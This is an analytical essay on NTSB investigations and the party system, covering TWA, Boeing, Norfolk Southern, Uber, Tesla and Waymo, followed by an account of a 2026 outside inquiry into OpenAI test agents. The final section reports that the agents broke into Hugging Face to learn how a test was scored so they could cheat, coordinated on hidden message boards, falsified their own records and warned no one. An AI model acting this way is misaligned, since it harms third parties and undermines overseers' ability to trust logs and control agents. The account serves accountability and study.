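Terry O'Reilly, a lawyer for some of the TWA families, wanted the NTSB to admit experts hired by the families. He said such experts had found evidence the parties missed. He also wanted the agency to use subpoenas more often. It rarely issued them because it preferred cooperation.

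### What RAND found

Before most of this reached the press, Hall had asked RAND, a nonprofit research organization, to examine the system. He faced conflicting pressure. Families and their lawyers thought the parties had too much access, while a national commission chaired by former congressman Norman Mineta had recommended giving the parties more by letting them contribute to the NTSB's analysis.

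*Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the party system works well in most circumstances, but also found conflicts of interest that could damage the integrity of an investigation, or appear to. In their account of the study, Featherston and Sterman attribute these conflicts to the risk of civil lawsuits and the tension between the NTSB and the FAA.

RAND wanted to repair the system. Before the report came out, Cynthia Lebow, the study's director, suggested that the NTSB get more help from NASA, the Air Force and universities to depend less on industry. Flight International reported that the study called the agency "insular" for neglecting such outside expertise. RAND also recommended a broader statement of what caused each accident, and better training, facilities and control of information.

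Investigators need training because they can't tell when a manufacturer is leaving something out if they don't understand the component. Lebow told Congress that NTSB staff worked 52 hours a week, against an industry average of 42, and that 40% of the most experienced employees reported receiving no training. These figures suggest that the agency was poorly placed to check what the parties told it.

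Lebow rejected O'Reilly's proposal. She expected that admitting experts for the families would make lawyers race to sign up clients, and she pointed out that families don't have inside knowledge of how aircraft work. The second point is weak, because O'Reilly wanted to send engineers, not relatives. The first is stronger. A manufacturer at least has information the NTSB needs, whereas an expert hired for a lawsuit would mostly bring another interest in the outcome.

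### The NTSB's reply

Hall defended the system mainly by pointing out that the parties take no part in the NTSB's analysis. He opposed the Mineta commission's proposal because it would give more privileges to an already privileged group and make everyone outside that group more suspicious.

That is a good answer to the fear that companies will write the conclusions, but it does little about missing facts. NTSB staff analyzing the TWA explosion couldn't consider a study they didn't know about, however independent their analysis was.

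Mineta offered a different defense, arguing that because each party wants to avoid blame, each will resist another's attempt to mislead the investigators. He told Salon that he couldn't remember a party ever withholding information. This mutual checking probably works well when several parties examine the same wreckage. If the engine manufacturer misdescribes a turbine blade, for example, the airline's mechanic can object.

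It works badly for the two cases above. No other party could have corrected Boeing about its own internal study. In the rudder case, Boeing and United both knew about the second 737 but didn't tell the NTSB until they had run their tests.

Hall also cited a case in the companies' favor. Boeing later found in its own tests that the 737's rudder system could jam, and it told the NTSB. The redesign and refitting cost well over $100 million. O'Reilly gave Boeing credit for this but didn't think the public should have to depend on a defendant's good faith. He was right that one honest disclosure can't show how many others companies failed to make. Still, the NTSB would probably have taken longer to find the flaw without Boeing.

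### What changed after RAND

The basic arrangement was still in place seven years after RAND's report, when the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2007) still listed the agency's heavy reliance on interested companies as an issue for Congress. Some experts were still urging the NTSB to build stronger ties with government laboratories and universities, so it had probably made little progress on that remedy.

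Before the NTSB rewrote its investigation rules in 2017, a party could lose its status for disobeying instructions or harming the investigation. The new rules list withholding information as a separate reason and let the NTSB suspend a party as well as remove it. The party form had already prohibited withholding, so the change mainly made the penalty explicit.

The duty to hand over internal reviews also helps, but it covers only reviews that a company carries out because of the accident, so it would not have covered the TWA study. For older documents, the NTSB depends on the general promise to withhold nothing and on someone at the company remembering that the document exists.

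### Boeing in June 2024

Boeing signed the party agreement for the door plug investigation on January 7, 2024, two days after the accident. In March the NTSB reminded the company in writing to protect investigative information. On June 25, Elizabeth Lund, a senior vice president responsible for quality, briefed reporters on improvements at Boeing's factories. The NTSB had not approved the briefing and didn't know about it beforehand.

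Two days later the director of the NTSB's aviation office wrote to Boeing's chief executive. The letter, NTSB (2024), accused the company of releasing non-public information and speculating about the cause of the accident. It also said Lund had falsely portrayed the investigation as a search for the person who worked on the door plug. The NTSB was still investigating a problem on a Southwest Airlines 737 when Boeing's chief engineer said it had nothing to do with design or manufacturing, and the letter objected to that statement too.

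The most serious complaint, which got less attention, was that some of what Lund told reporters was either inaccurate or new to the NTSB. If it was accurate and new, Boeing should have told the investigators first.

The NTSB considered removing Boeing as a party, as it had removed Tesla from an investigation in 2018, but decided on lesser penalties:

- Boeing lost access to the information the NTSB produced as it built the factual record.
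- It was no longer a party to the August hearing, so it could not question other participants.
- The NTSB planned to subpoena company witnesses for the hearing, and expected Lund to be one of them.
- The NTSB reported the disclosures to the Department of Justice.

The report to the Department of Justice could have cost Boeing the most, though the sanctions themselves included no fine. The NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) notes that the department was already investigating Boeing in connection with an agreement that had let the company avoid prosecution over its dealings with the FAA before two fatal 737 MAX crashes. Swezey (2024) reports that Boeing apologized the same day, saying that its comments had "overstepped the NTSB's role as the source of investigative information".

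Keeping Boeing as a party helped the NTSB because the company still had to supply information and follow instructions, even though it lost many of the benefits of being a party. Removing it would have ended those duties along with the remaining benefits, and investigators would have had to rely more on subpoenas to learn how Boeing's factory worked.

The penalty doesn't seem to have seriously hampered the investigation, which ended about a year later with a probable cause that centered on Boeing's failures. This is only modest evidence that the NTSB can do without a manufacturer's full participation, because Boeing had already been a full party for more than five months, including during all the work at the scene.

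### Norfolk Southern and East Palestine

On the day of Lund's briefing, the Board was in Ohio to vote on its report about an accident involving another party, Norfolk Southern. One of the railroad's freight trains had derailed in East Palestine in February 2023 while carrying hazardous chemicals. Three days later, crews deliberately released and burned vinyl chloride from five tank cars because they feared an explosion. The NTSB concluded that the release and burn had been unnecessary.

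At the meeting, Homendy accused the railroad of abusing the party system. She said it had delayed or failed to provide information and had developed its own evidence outside the investigation. She also described a conversation with a company executive that she had taken as a threat. Norfolk Southern defended its conduct and its cooperation with the investigation.

If Homendy's account is right, this was worse than what Boeing did, because missing or late information can change what investigators can find out, whereas the NTSB can correct a premature press briefing that misleads the public. Yet the NTSB announced no restrictions on Norfolk Southern comparable to Boeing's. The head of the agency publicly rebuked the railroad, which hurt its reputation but didn't reduce its access.

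One likely reason is that Boeing's breach was easier to prove. The NTSB could compare a transcript of the briefing with the agreement. When a company hands over a document late, it may be obstructing the investigation deliberately or just be disorganized, and it can take months to tell which. Timing also mattered, because the NTSB could still exclude Boeing from a hearing and a year of fact-gathering. By the time Homendy publicly complained about Norfolk Southern, the investigation was over and there was almost nothing left to exclude the company from.

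## NTSB investigations of crashes involving automated driving

The NTSB can read an airliner's flight recorders without much help from the manufacturer. But Bloomberg's *A Feature of Tesla Cars Makes Crashes Especially Hard to Solve* (2018) reported that the agency needed automakers' help just to view the data from cars that partly or fully drive themselves. The company under investigation may therefore be the only one that can explain the main evidence.

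Between May 2016 and March 2019, the NTSB investigated four crashes of cars in partial automation mode, three of them fatal. Partial automation can steer and control speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) also lists a minor crash in Las Vegas involving a highly automated shuttle on its first day of service. It describes a crash in Tempe, Arizona, as the first fatal one involving a test vehicle under an automated system's control.

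### A death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, outside a crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had equipped the SUV with an automated driving system that it was still developing. An Uber employee, the vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The system had been driving for about 19 minutes when the crash happened.

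The NTSB heard about the crash the next day and chose to launch a team. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives no reason for the launch, but a first death involving a new technology clearly fits the agency's criteria.

The NTSB team covered highway factors, vehicle factors, motor carrier operations, human performance and onboard recorders, with help from the agency's research and engineering office. Uber, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation were parties to the investigation.

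None of those specialties is specific to driving software, so the NTSB also formed a vehicle automation group to study it. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists three members: Ensar Becic of the NTSB, who chaired the group, and one employee each from Uber and Volvo, whose products were under investigation.

### Getting the data and checking it

Uber gave investigators records of the whole trip, including the 39 minutes the SUV spent on public roads. The records covered what the sensors detected, how the software classified it, and what the cameras filmed. Uber also played back the sensor data at the investigators' request, and the investigators used it to build a timeline.

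Investigators could check some of this against other sources. Volvo's control modules had recorded the seconds around the impact, and their data on the SUV's movement matched Uber's. The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the system's tablet just before the crash. But records that Tempe police obtained from streaming companies showed her account had been playing a television show for the entire trip, and the tablet's data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes.

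Only Uber's system recorded how the software classified the pedestrian, so the NTSB had to trust Uber's logs on that point. The logs made the company look bad, which is some reason to believe them.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the pedestrian | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
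| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between stationary and traveling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the SUV's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the SUV's path; too late to steer around; held off braking for one second |
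| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No new classification | Operator took the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

### Why the software didn't stop the car

The sensors detected the pedestrian, a woman walking steadily across the road, early enough for the car to respond. But whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new, stationary object. When it kept one classification long enough to predict movement, it predicted that an object classified as a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane.

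The NTSB explains very well what the software did with each wrong classification, but it doesn't clearly explain why the software made them. One passage of its report says the software never classified her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. But another says the system could classify people away from crosswalks as pedestrians, and even predict that they would cross, if it tracked them consistently. The analysis adds only that identifying objects is challenging for any such system.

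Uber deliberately built in the braking delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the system waited one second to verify the hazard or let the operator take over. It did not warn the operator when that second began. If, after the wait, even the hardest braking the system allowed could not prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard just to make the collision less severe.

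Braking during that second would have reduced the impact speed. If the SUV had started braking at its limit 1.2 seconds before impact, and had reached full braking instantly, it would have hit her at under 20 mph. The real reduction would have been smaller, because brakes take time to build force and Uber had limited how quickly they could do so.

Volvo had built emergency braking into the SUV, but that system switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on. The SUV missed the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

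Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the collision or slowed significantly. Uber also ran a simulation and reported that its newer software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The NTSB's report cites no comparable outside test of Uber's claim.

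### From the operator to the company and the state

The operator had been looking down for about a third of the time the SUV was moving, and she looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system.

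The NTSB also asked why the operator had stopped paying attention. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Decades of research show that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and that they watch less closely the better it works. Researchers call this automation complacency. If the investigation had stopped at her phone use, it would have recommended little beyond telling operators to put their phones away.

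Uber had made the problem worse. About five months before the crash, it had begun replacing its two-person crews with single operators, partly to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. In those checks, they found 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year. The company had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager.

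The NTSB therefore named Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB cited Uber and the department even though both were parties to the investigation.

Whether the operator's inattention should have come first is debatable. Uber had designed a system that depended on a person staying attentive, which people do badly in that role. But everyone expected the unfinished software to make mistakes, and the operator's job was to stop those mistakes from hurting anyone. The order probably matters more to the public than to safety, because the recommendations dealt with the company and its regulators.

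In one of its six recommendations, the NTSB asked Uber to finish setting up a formal system for managing safety. In two others, it asked Arizona to require applications for testing and have experts review them, and in a fourth it asked an association of motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same. In the last two, it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate the assessments itself. At the time, submission was voluntary, and NHTSA did not approve or reject the assessments.

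Uber made safety changes before the Board adopted the final report 20 months after the crash. When the company resumed testing in December 2018, it had put a second person back in each car, stopped delaying emergency braking and left Volvo's system on. NTSB investigators had told Uber about safety problems as they found them. That probably helped, but Uber had also commissioned its own reviews and had planned some changes before the crash.

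NHTSA seems to have moved more slowly than the other recipients. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, an overview of its automation cases, marks the recommendations to Uber and the administrators' association as closed, but not the two to NHTSA.

### How Tesla lost its party status

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, at about 71 mph, and the driver, Walter Huang, died. The NTSB sent two investigators to the scene, according to Bloomberg's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018), and made Tesla a party. Only Tesla could read the car's data, and the agency said it needed the company's help "to decode the data the vehicle recorded".

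On March 30, Tesla published some of its findings. Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, had been on, and the car had not detected Huang's hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. A week later Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, explained the party rules to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, by phone and warned him that the agency typically removes parties that break them. Musk replied that Tesla wanted to stay.

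On April 10, Tesla argued in another statement that the crash could only have happened because Huang wasn't paying attention. The next day, Sumwalt told Musk that Tesla was no longer a party. In a letter confirming the decision (NTSB, 2018), he objected that the statement was incomplete and analytical and that it speculated about the cause.

Tesla insisted that it had withdrawn before the NTSB removed it, because it would not accept an agreement that kept information from the public for more than a year. Sumwalt answered that nothing in the agreement prevents a company from acting quickly against a threat to safety. Torque News' *Tesla's Response After NTSB Removed It From Model X Crash Investigation* (2018) includes both statements in full. Tesla had a point, because a year is a long time for other owners of the same car to wait for information. But its April 10 statement mainly argued about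 blame, which owners didn't urgently need to read about.

The final report also shows why the NTSB objects to early explanations. Tesla was partly right, because Huang was distracted, probably by a game on his phone. But the probable cause begins with Autopilot, whose limitations led it to steer the car out of its lane and into the paved wedge before an exit. The NTSB's summary page, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, explains that the agency also blamed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers' attention.

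### What the NTSB could get without Tesla as a party

Tesla lost its access to the investigation, but the NTSB still expected the company to answer requests for data and could subpoena it if it refused. Tesla also remained a party to two other NTSB investigations, which gave it a reason to keep a working relationship with the agency.

The NTSB obtained data showing that Huang was using Tesla's adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping systems. The NTSB's summary doesn't include who decoded the data or when. Tesla had been helping before the NTSB removed it from the investigation, and Bloomberg reported in early April that there was no evidence Tesla had withheld anything. The NTSB was evidently able to finish the investigation after removing Tesla, but it is much less certain that it could have managed without Tesla from the start.

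A subpoena can force a company to hand over a file, but investigators may still be unable to read it. They could also demand an explanation, but they would have trouble checking one that came only from the company. The NTSB had already faced this problem after an earlier fatal crash of a Tesla Model S. Electronic Design reports that no commercial tool could read that car's data, so investigators relied on Tesla to convert it into usable measurements.

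The NTSB's laboratories can supply some of the missing data. After a fire destroyed the data storage in a Tesla that crashed in Texas, the agency took the car's damaged airbag control module to its recorder laboratory. Such a module can show speed, acceleration and seat belt use. It can't show what the driving software detected or how the software classified what it detected, which was the most important evidence in the Tempe investigation.

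In 2017 the NTSB asked federal regulators to define what data automated vehicles must record and to make the data readily available. NHTSA replied in February 2018 that it was working on a standard with industry groups and would rely on voluntary guidance in the meantime. The NTSB was still raising the issue after a fatal March 2024 crash in Philadelphia involving Ford's partial automation system.

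The NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* also lists "inadequate manufacturer awareness of crash events" among the problems in that case. A manufacturer that doesn't know its system was on during a crash can't preserve the data or tell anyone. The NTSB also faults Ford's implementation of the system and describes a similar crash in San Antonio a week earlier.

### Waymo and the school buses

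One NTSB investigation of automated driving began without a crash. During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, after Texas officials had counted at least 19 violations, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

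The violations continued, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported that the school district had by then counted about two dozen violations, none involving a collision. A rule based only on deaths or damage would have excluded the case. It mattered because the violations kept happening and the next one could injure a child.

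The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), focuses on the morning of January 12. An empty Waymo car approached a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car was the first vehicle to stop. Its system then sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

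In this incident the software at first acted correctly, but then a worker hundreds of miles away gave it the wrong answer. Investigators will need to find out what the worker could see, how much time and training the worker had, and why the car went ahead while the stop arms were still out. They would miss much of this if they studied only the driving software.

Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the incident is poor evidence against Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. That doesn't excuse Waymo for passing it.

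The bus had outside cameras, so investigators had video of the car's movements that didn't come from Waymo. They probably still needed Waymo for information about the exchange with the remote worker. Waymo and the school district are the two parties to the investigation.

The NTSB announced in January that investigators would travel to Austin, according to School Bus Fleet. The preliminary report doesn't describe a trip or name a lead investigator. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported that the agency later added a March 25 violation to the same investigation.

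The NTSB is separately investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a student near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The student reported minor injuries. A remote worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. NHTSA opened its own inquiry after Waymo reported the crash, according to the agency's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

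Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reported that the NTSB had published preliminary findings in both cases by early March. Phil Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety, expected the final school bus report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean early 2027 at the soonest.

### Which skills the NTSB had and which it borrowed

The ordinary highway team did much of the work in Tempe. Its specialists established that the SUV had no mechanical fault, that the streetlights were bright enough, and that nothing had blocked the operator's view. They also worked out where she had been looking and how Uber supervised its operators. Most of the findings about Uber's safety culture came from interviews, company policies and personnel records, as they might have after a bus crash.

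Reconstructing the software timeline required a skill that wasn't on the original list. An NTSB investigator with a background in vehicle automation could ask Uber for the right records and notice that reclassifying an object erased its history. One investigator was enough partly because Uber cooperated and partly because the software kept a readable log of its classifications and predictions. The job would have been much harder if the system had turned camera images directly into steering commands.

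The NTSB relied on other organizations for the rest of the work. Police helped with the phone records and a nighttime visibility test, and an FAA laboratory tested the pedestrian's blood. The NTSB depended on simulations by Volvo and Uber to assess whether different software would have prevented the crash. It could compare Volvo's simulation with Thatcham's track test, but it had no similar check on Uber's.

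The most serious gap in the team is that investigators can't run the software themselves, so they can't easily test a manufacturer's explanation or find out why the software misclassified someone. The NTSB could hire more automation specialists, but they would also need a working copy of the system, the recorded sensor data and enough computing power to replay the crash. A manufacturer could provide all of that under the party agreement, with an NTSB specialist choosing the tests.

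The Waymo investigations probably need less new expertise in some respects. Human performance specialists already study how controllers and pilots misunderstand each other, and an exchange between a car and a remote worker raises similar questions about workload, training and what information each side has. But investigators can interview only the remote worker, so they need the car's records to reconstruct its side of the exchange.

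## The 2026 outside inquiry into OpenAI's agents

In the summer of 2026, three researchers investigated a failure at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, without subpoena power. When the NTSB asked Uber for its driving logs, both sides knew the agency could subpoena them.

That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own.) OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, to study how the agents behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

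### How the inquiry started

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI did not realize the agents were its own until at least a week after their first problematic behavior. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI promised a review with outside advisors, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee. It also said it would work with METR, and the two reached an agreement on July 29.

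OpenAI did all this voluntarily. Platformer pointed out that nothing required the company to make so much detail public.

The investigators started work on the evening of July 29, 16 days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. An NTSB team usually reaches a major accident within about a day, but an airline generally knows when one of its planes has crashed. In this case, Hugging Face found the damage first, and the cause was in OpenAI's computers. A team that left on July 14 might well have gone to Hugging Face and learned of OpenAI's involvement only later.

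METR took no payment. OpenAI did give the investigators free use of its models to analyze the evidence, which they valued at about $400,000.

### Three visits

OpenAI planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. Their main evidence was transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. Most were extremely long.

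On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts it had selected, then about 200 more when they asked for broader data. The investigators also asked for a full copy of the messages the agents had sent one another and received it late on the last day. They drew no confident conclusions in their first draft.

On the second visit, the investigators checked how much relevant activity was missing from the transcripts they had, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They took 100 of the agents' messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack. They could trace only three of those 15 to an agent whose transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

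The investigators had already proposed a way to collect a fuller set of transcripts, but OpenAI decided against it at first because it would take substantial extra time. After the investigators' second draft described the gap, OpenAI gathered about 1,200 transcripts using a simpler and broader search. Some of these were already in the earlier set, so the total came to about 1,300. This time the investigators could link 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the set.

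The extra visits are good evidence that OpenAI cooperated, but they also show how much the inquiry depended on its willingness to cooperate. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying some of their own records, so a report based on the original two days would probably have left this out.

The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. They also couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Encrypting the model may have preserved it for a later investigation, but these investigators couldn't test whether it would do the same thing again in a similar situation.

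### What the investigators found

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI had first reported that the agents' goal was to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that their main aim was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat undetected. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be hacked in the required way, so many agents had an impossible task. The agents also expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, but OpenAI had not set up such a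 check.

This changes which fixes look useful, because better protection for the answers would help against theft but do little about impossible tasks. Even without legal powers, an outside team can correct an early explanation, much as the NTSB corrected Tesla's account of the Mountain View crash.

The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as outside their assigned tasks. The investigators searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though three to six had briefly considered it.

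Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators, and the attack faded. The investigators suspected that some outside process had ended the runs, but they didn't know what it was. OpenAI's own system logs might have shown why the agents stopped.

### Evidence that the agents could change

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries that showed an agent taking one action when it had taken another. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. They couldn't rule out more serious falsification, which would be hard to see in the transcript if done skillfully. NTSB investigators sometimes have to work with a burned or broken flight recorder, but they don't normally have to consider whether the system they are investigating altered its own record.

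OpenAI added to the uncertainty by not copying the message board until July 20, a week after the attack ended. By July 19, agents had gained enough control over the system holding the board that they could probably have edited or deleted messages. The investigators thought any such changes were unlikely to have materially affected their copy.

OpenAI had also erased an earlier message board on July 6, when it replaced the same system to fix a security problem. Because the erasure came before the attack, it is not a sign of a cover-up. But the investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6, so they knew little about how the behavior had developed.

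In *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026), Fortune's AI editor asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the agents' logs. The investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. They attributed the gap partly to technical resets that had wiped some of the agents' recent records. Other transcripts seemed to end early for reasons the investigators couldn't determine.

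Even the surviving records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. The model once overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive.

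The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have caught a lie. Another company's model could have provided a partial check. Legal powers would not have solved this problem, because even if investigators had subpoenaed every transcript, they would not have had time to read them all. The NTSB would have had the same difficulty, even with a team several times larger.

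### Who controlled the questions and the text

OpenAI set the period for the inquiry, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the evidence dated from July 7 or later. The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed

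The agreement excluded how training had produced the behavior, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. It also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes, and the agents' continuing intrusion into OpenAI's systems after July 13. OpenAI asked for this last exclusion.

Similar limits would have prevented most of the Tempe investigation's recommendations, which came from findings about Uber's management and Arizona's oversight, not about the software.

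OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. It also removed some details of how the internal model had been trained and used, citing intellectual property.

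The investigators had one useful safeguard, a statement at the front of the report that OpenAI had not removed anything important without acknowledgment in the text.

OpenAI commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. The NTSB, by contrast, does not share its draft analysis with the companies involved. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before both reports came out on the same day.

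### Comparison with an NTSB launch

| | METR and Redwood inquiry | NTSB investigation of a major accident |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | OpenAI's invitation | Federal law or the agency's own decision |
| Speed | 16 days after the attack ended | Usually within about a day |
| Team | Three people | 16 to nearly 50 staff in recent launches, plus specialists from the parties |
| Leadership | No leader named | One investigator-in-charge |
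| Access | Data and interviews on request; no use of the main model | Power to enter sites, copy records, question witnesses and issue subpoenas |
| Custody of evidence | OpenAI | The NTSB, which also controls testing |
| Right to publish | OpenAI could remove non-public information | The NTSB decides, after notice to companies about trade secrets |

The inquiry compares better with the NTSB on how quickly it published. The investigators finished in four weeks, about as long as the NTSB takes to issue a preliminary report, and their report had much more analysis than a preliminary one. Judging it against a final NTSB report would be unfair, because those take far longer.

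The two arrangements also differ in who leads the investigation. Manufacturers' engineers join the NTSB's working groups, whereas the outsiders joined an investigation that OpenAI was already running. OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outsiders' assessment had "informed its own analysis". It had also hired advisors, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings.

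### Whether it was independent

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that he compared the inquiry to a plane crash investigation in which someone had already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators had only days to read thousands of pages of logs. According to Kahn, Wildeford also thought the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation in this way.

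He is right about the restrictions, and the investigators had far too little time to read the evidence themselves. The wreckage comparison is overstated, because most of the records from the attack survived. It fits the erased message board better and, to some extent, the internal model, which no one outside OpenAI could test.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, saw a more lasting problem in how groups like METR depend on companies for continued access. They have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing it. He wanted dozens of people with no relationship to the company to investigate for as long as they needed.

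The best evidence for Krueger's argument is a footnote in which the investigators themselves wrote that a difficult experience might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this concern had affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, praised OpenAI's staff as forthcoming, and called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations.

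Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, disputed the need for so much secrecy. She pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect. The NTSB routinely handles trade secrets, which supports her argument. But federal rules protect those secrets, while OpenAI had only an agreement with two private organizations.

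Two experts quoted by Common Dreams complained more broadly that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack had needed OpenAI's consent.

The findings still have value. The investigators published the terms that critics now object to, revealed that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts had missed most of the attack, and corrected the early account of the agents' motive. A team that only wanted to please its host would probably have done less. The investigators' answers to the seven questions therefore seem credible, but OpenAI had a large say in what the questions were.

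The drawback of that became clearer within two weeks, when Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had earlier used a German programming wiki as another message board. OpenAI confirmed this only after the report. According to Nolan, the agents had spent about two months there sharing ways to cheat on tests, and independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI considered the episode similar to others it had disclosed and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents.

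The METR investigators had come close to this. Several OpenAI researchers told them that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. But the agreement excluded any wider pattern from the investigation, so they could mention the lead in a footnote but could not pursue it. An NTSB investigator-in-charge who heard something similar from an airline's mechanics could ask for the records of every affected aircraft.

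Members of Congress had little more success by writing letters. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face attack, and that the company refused to answer. On September 9, Senator Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI, accusing it of limiting independent accountability and asking for a list of all such incidents by September 24 (Blumenthal, 2026).

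### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

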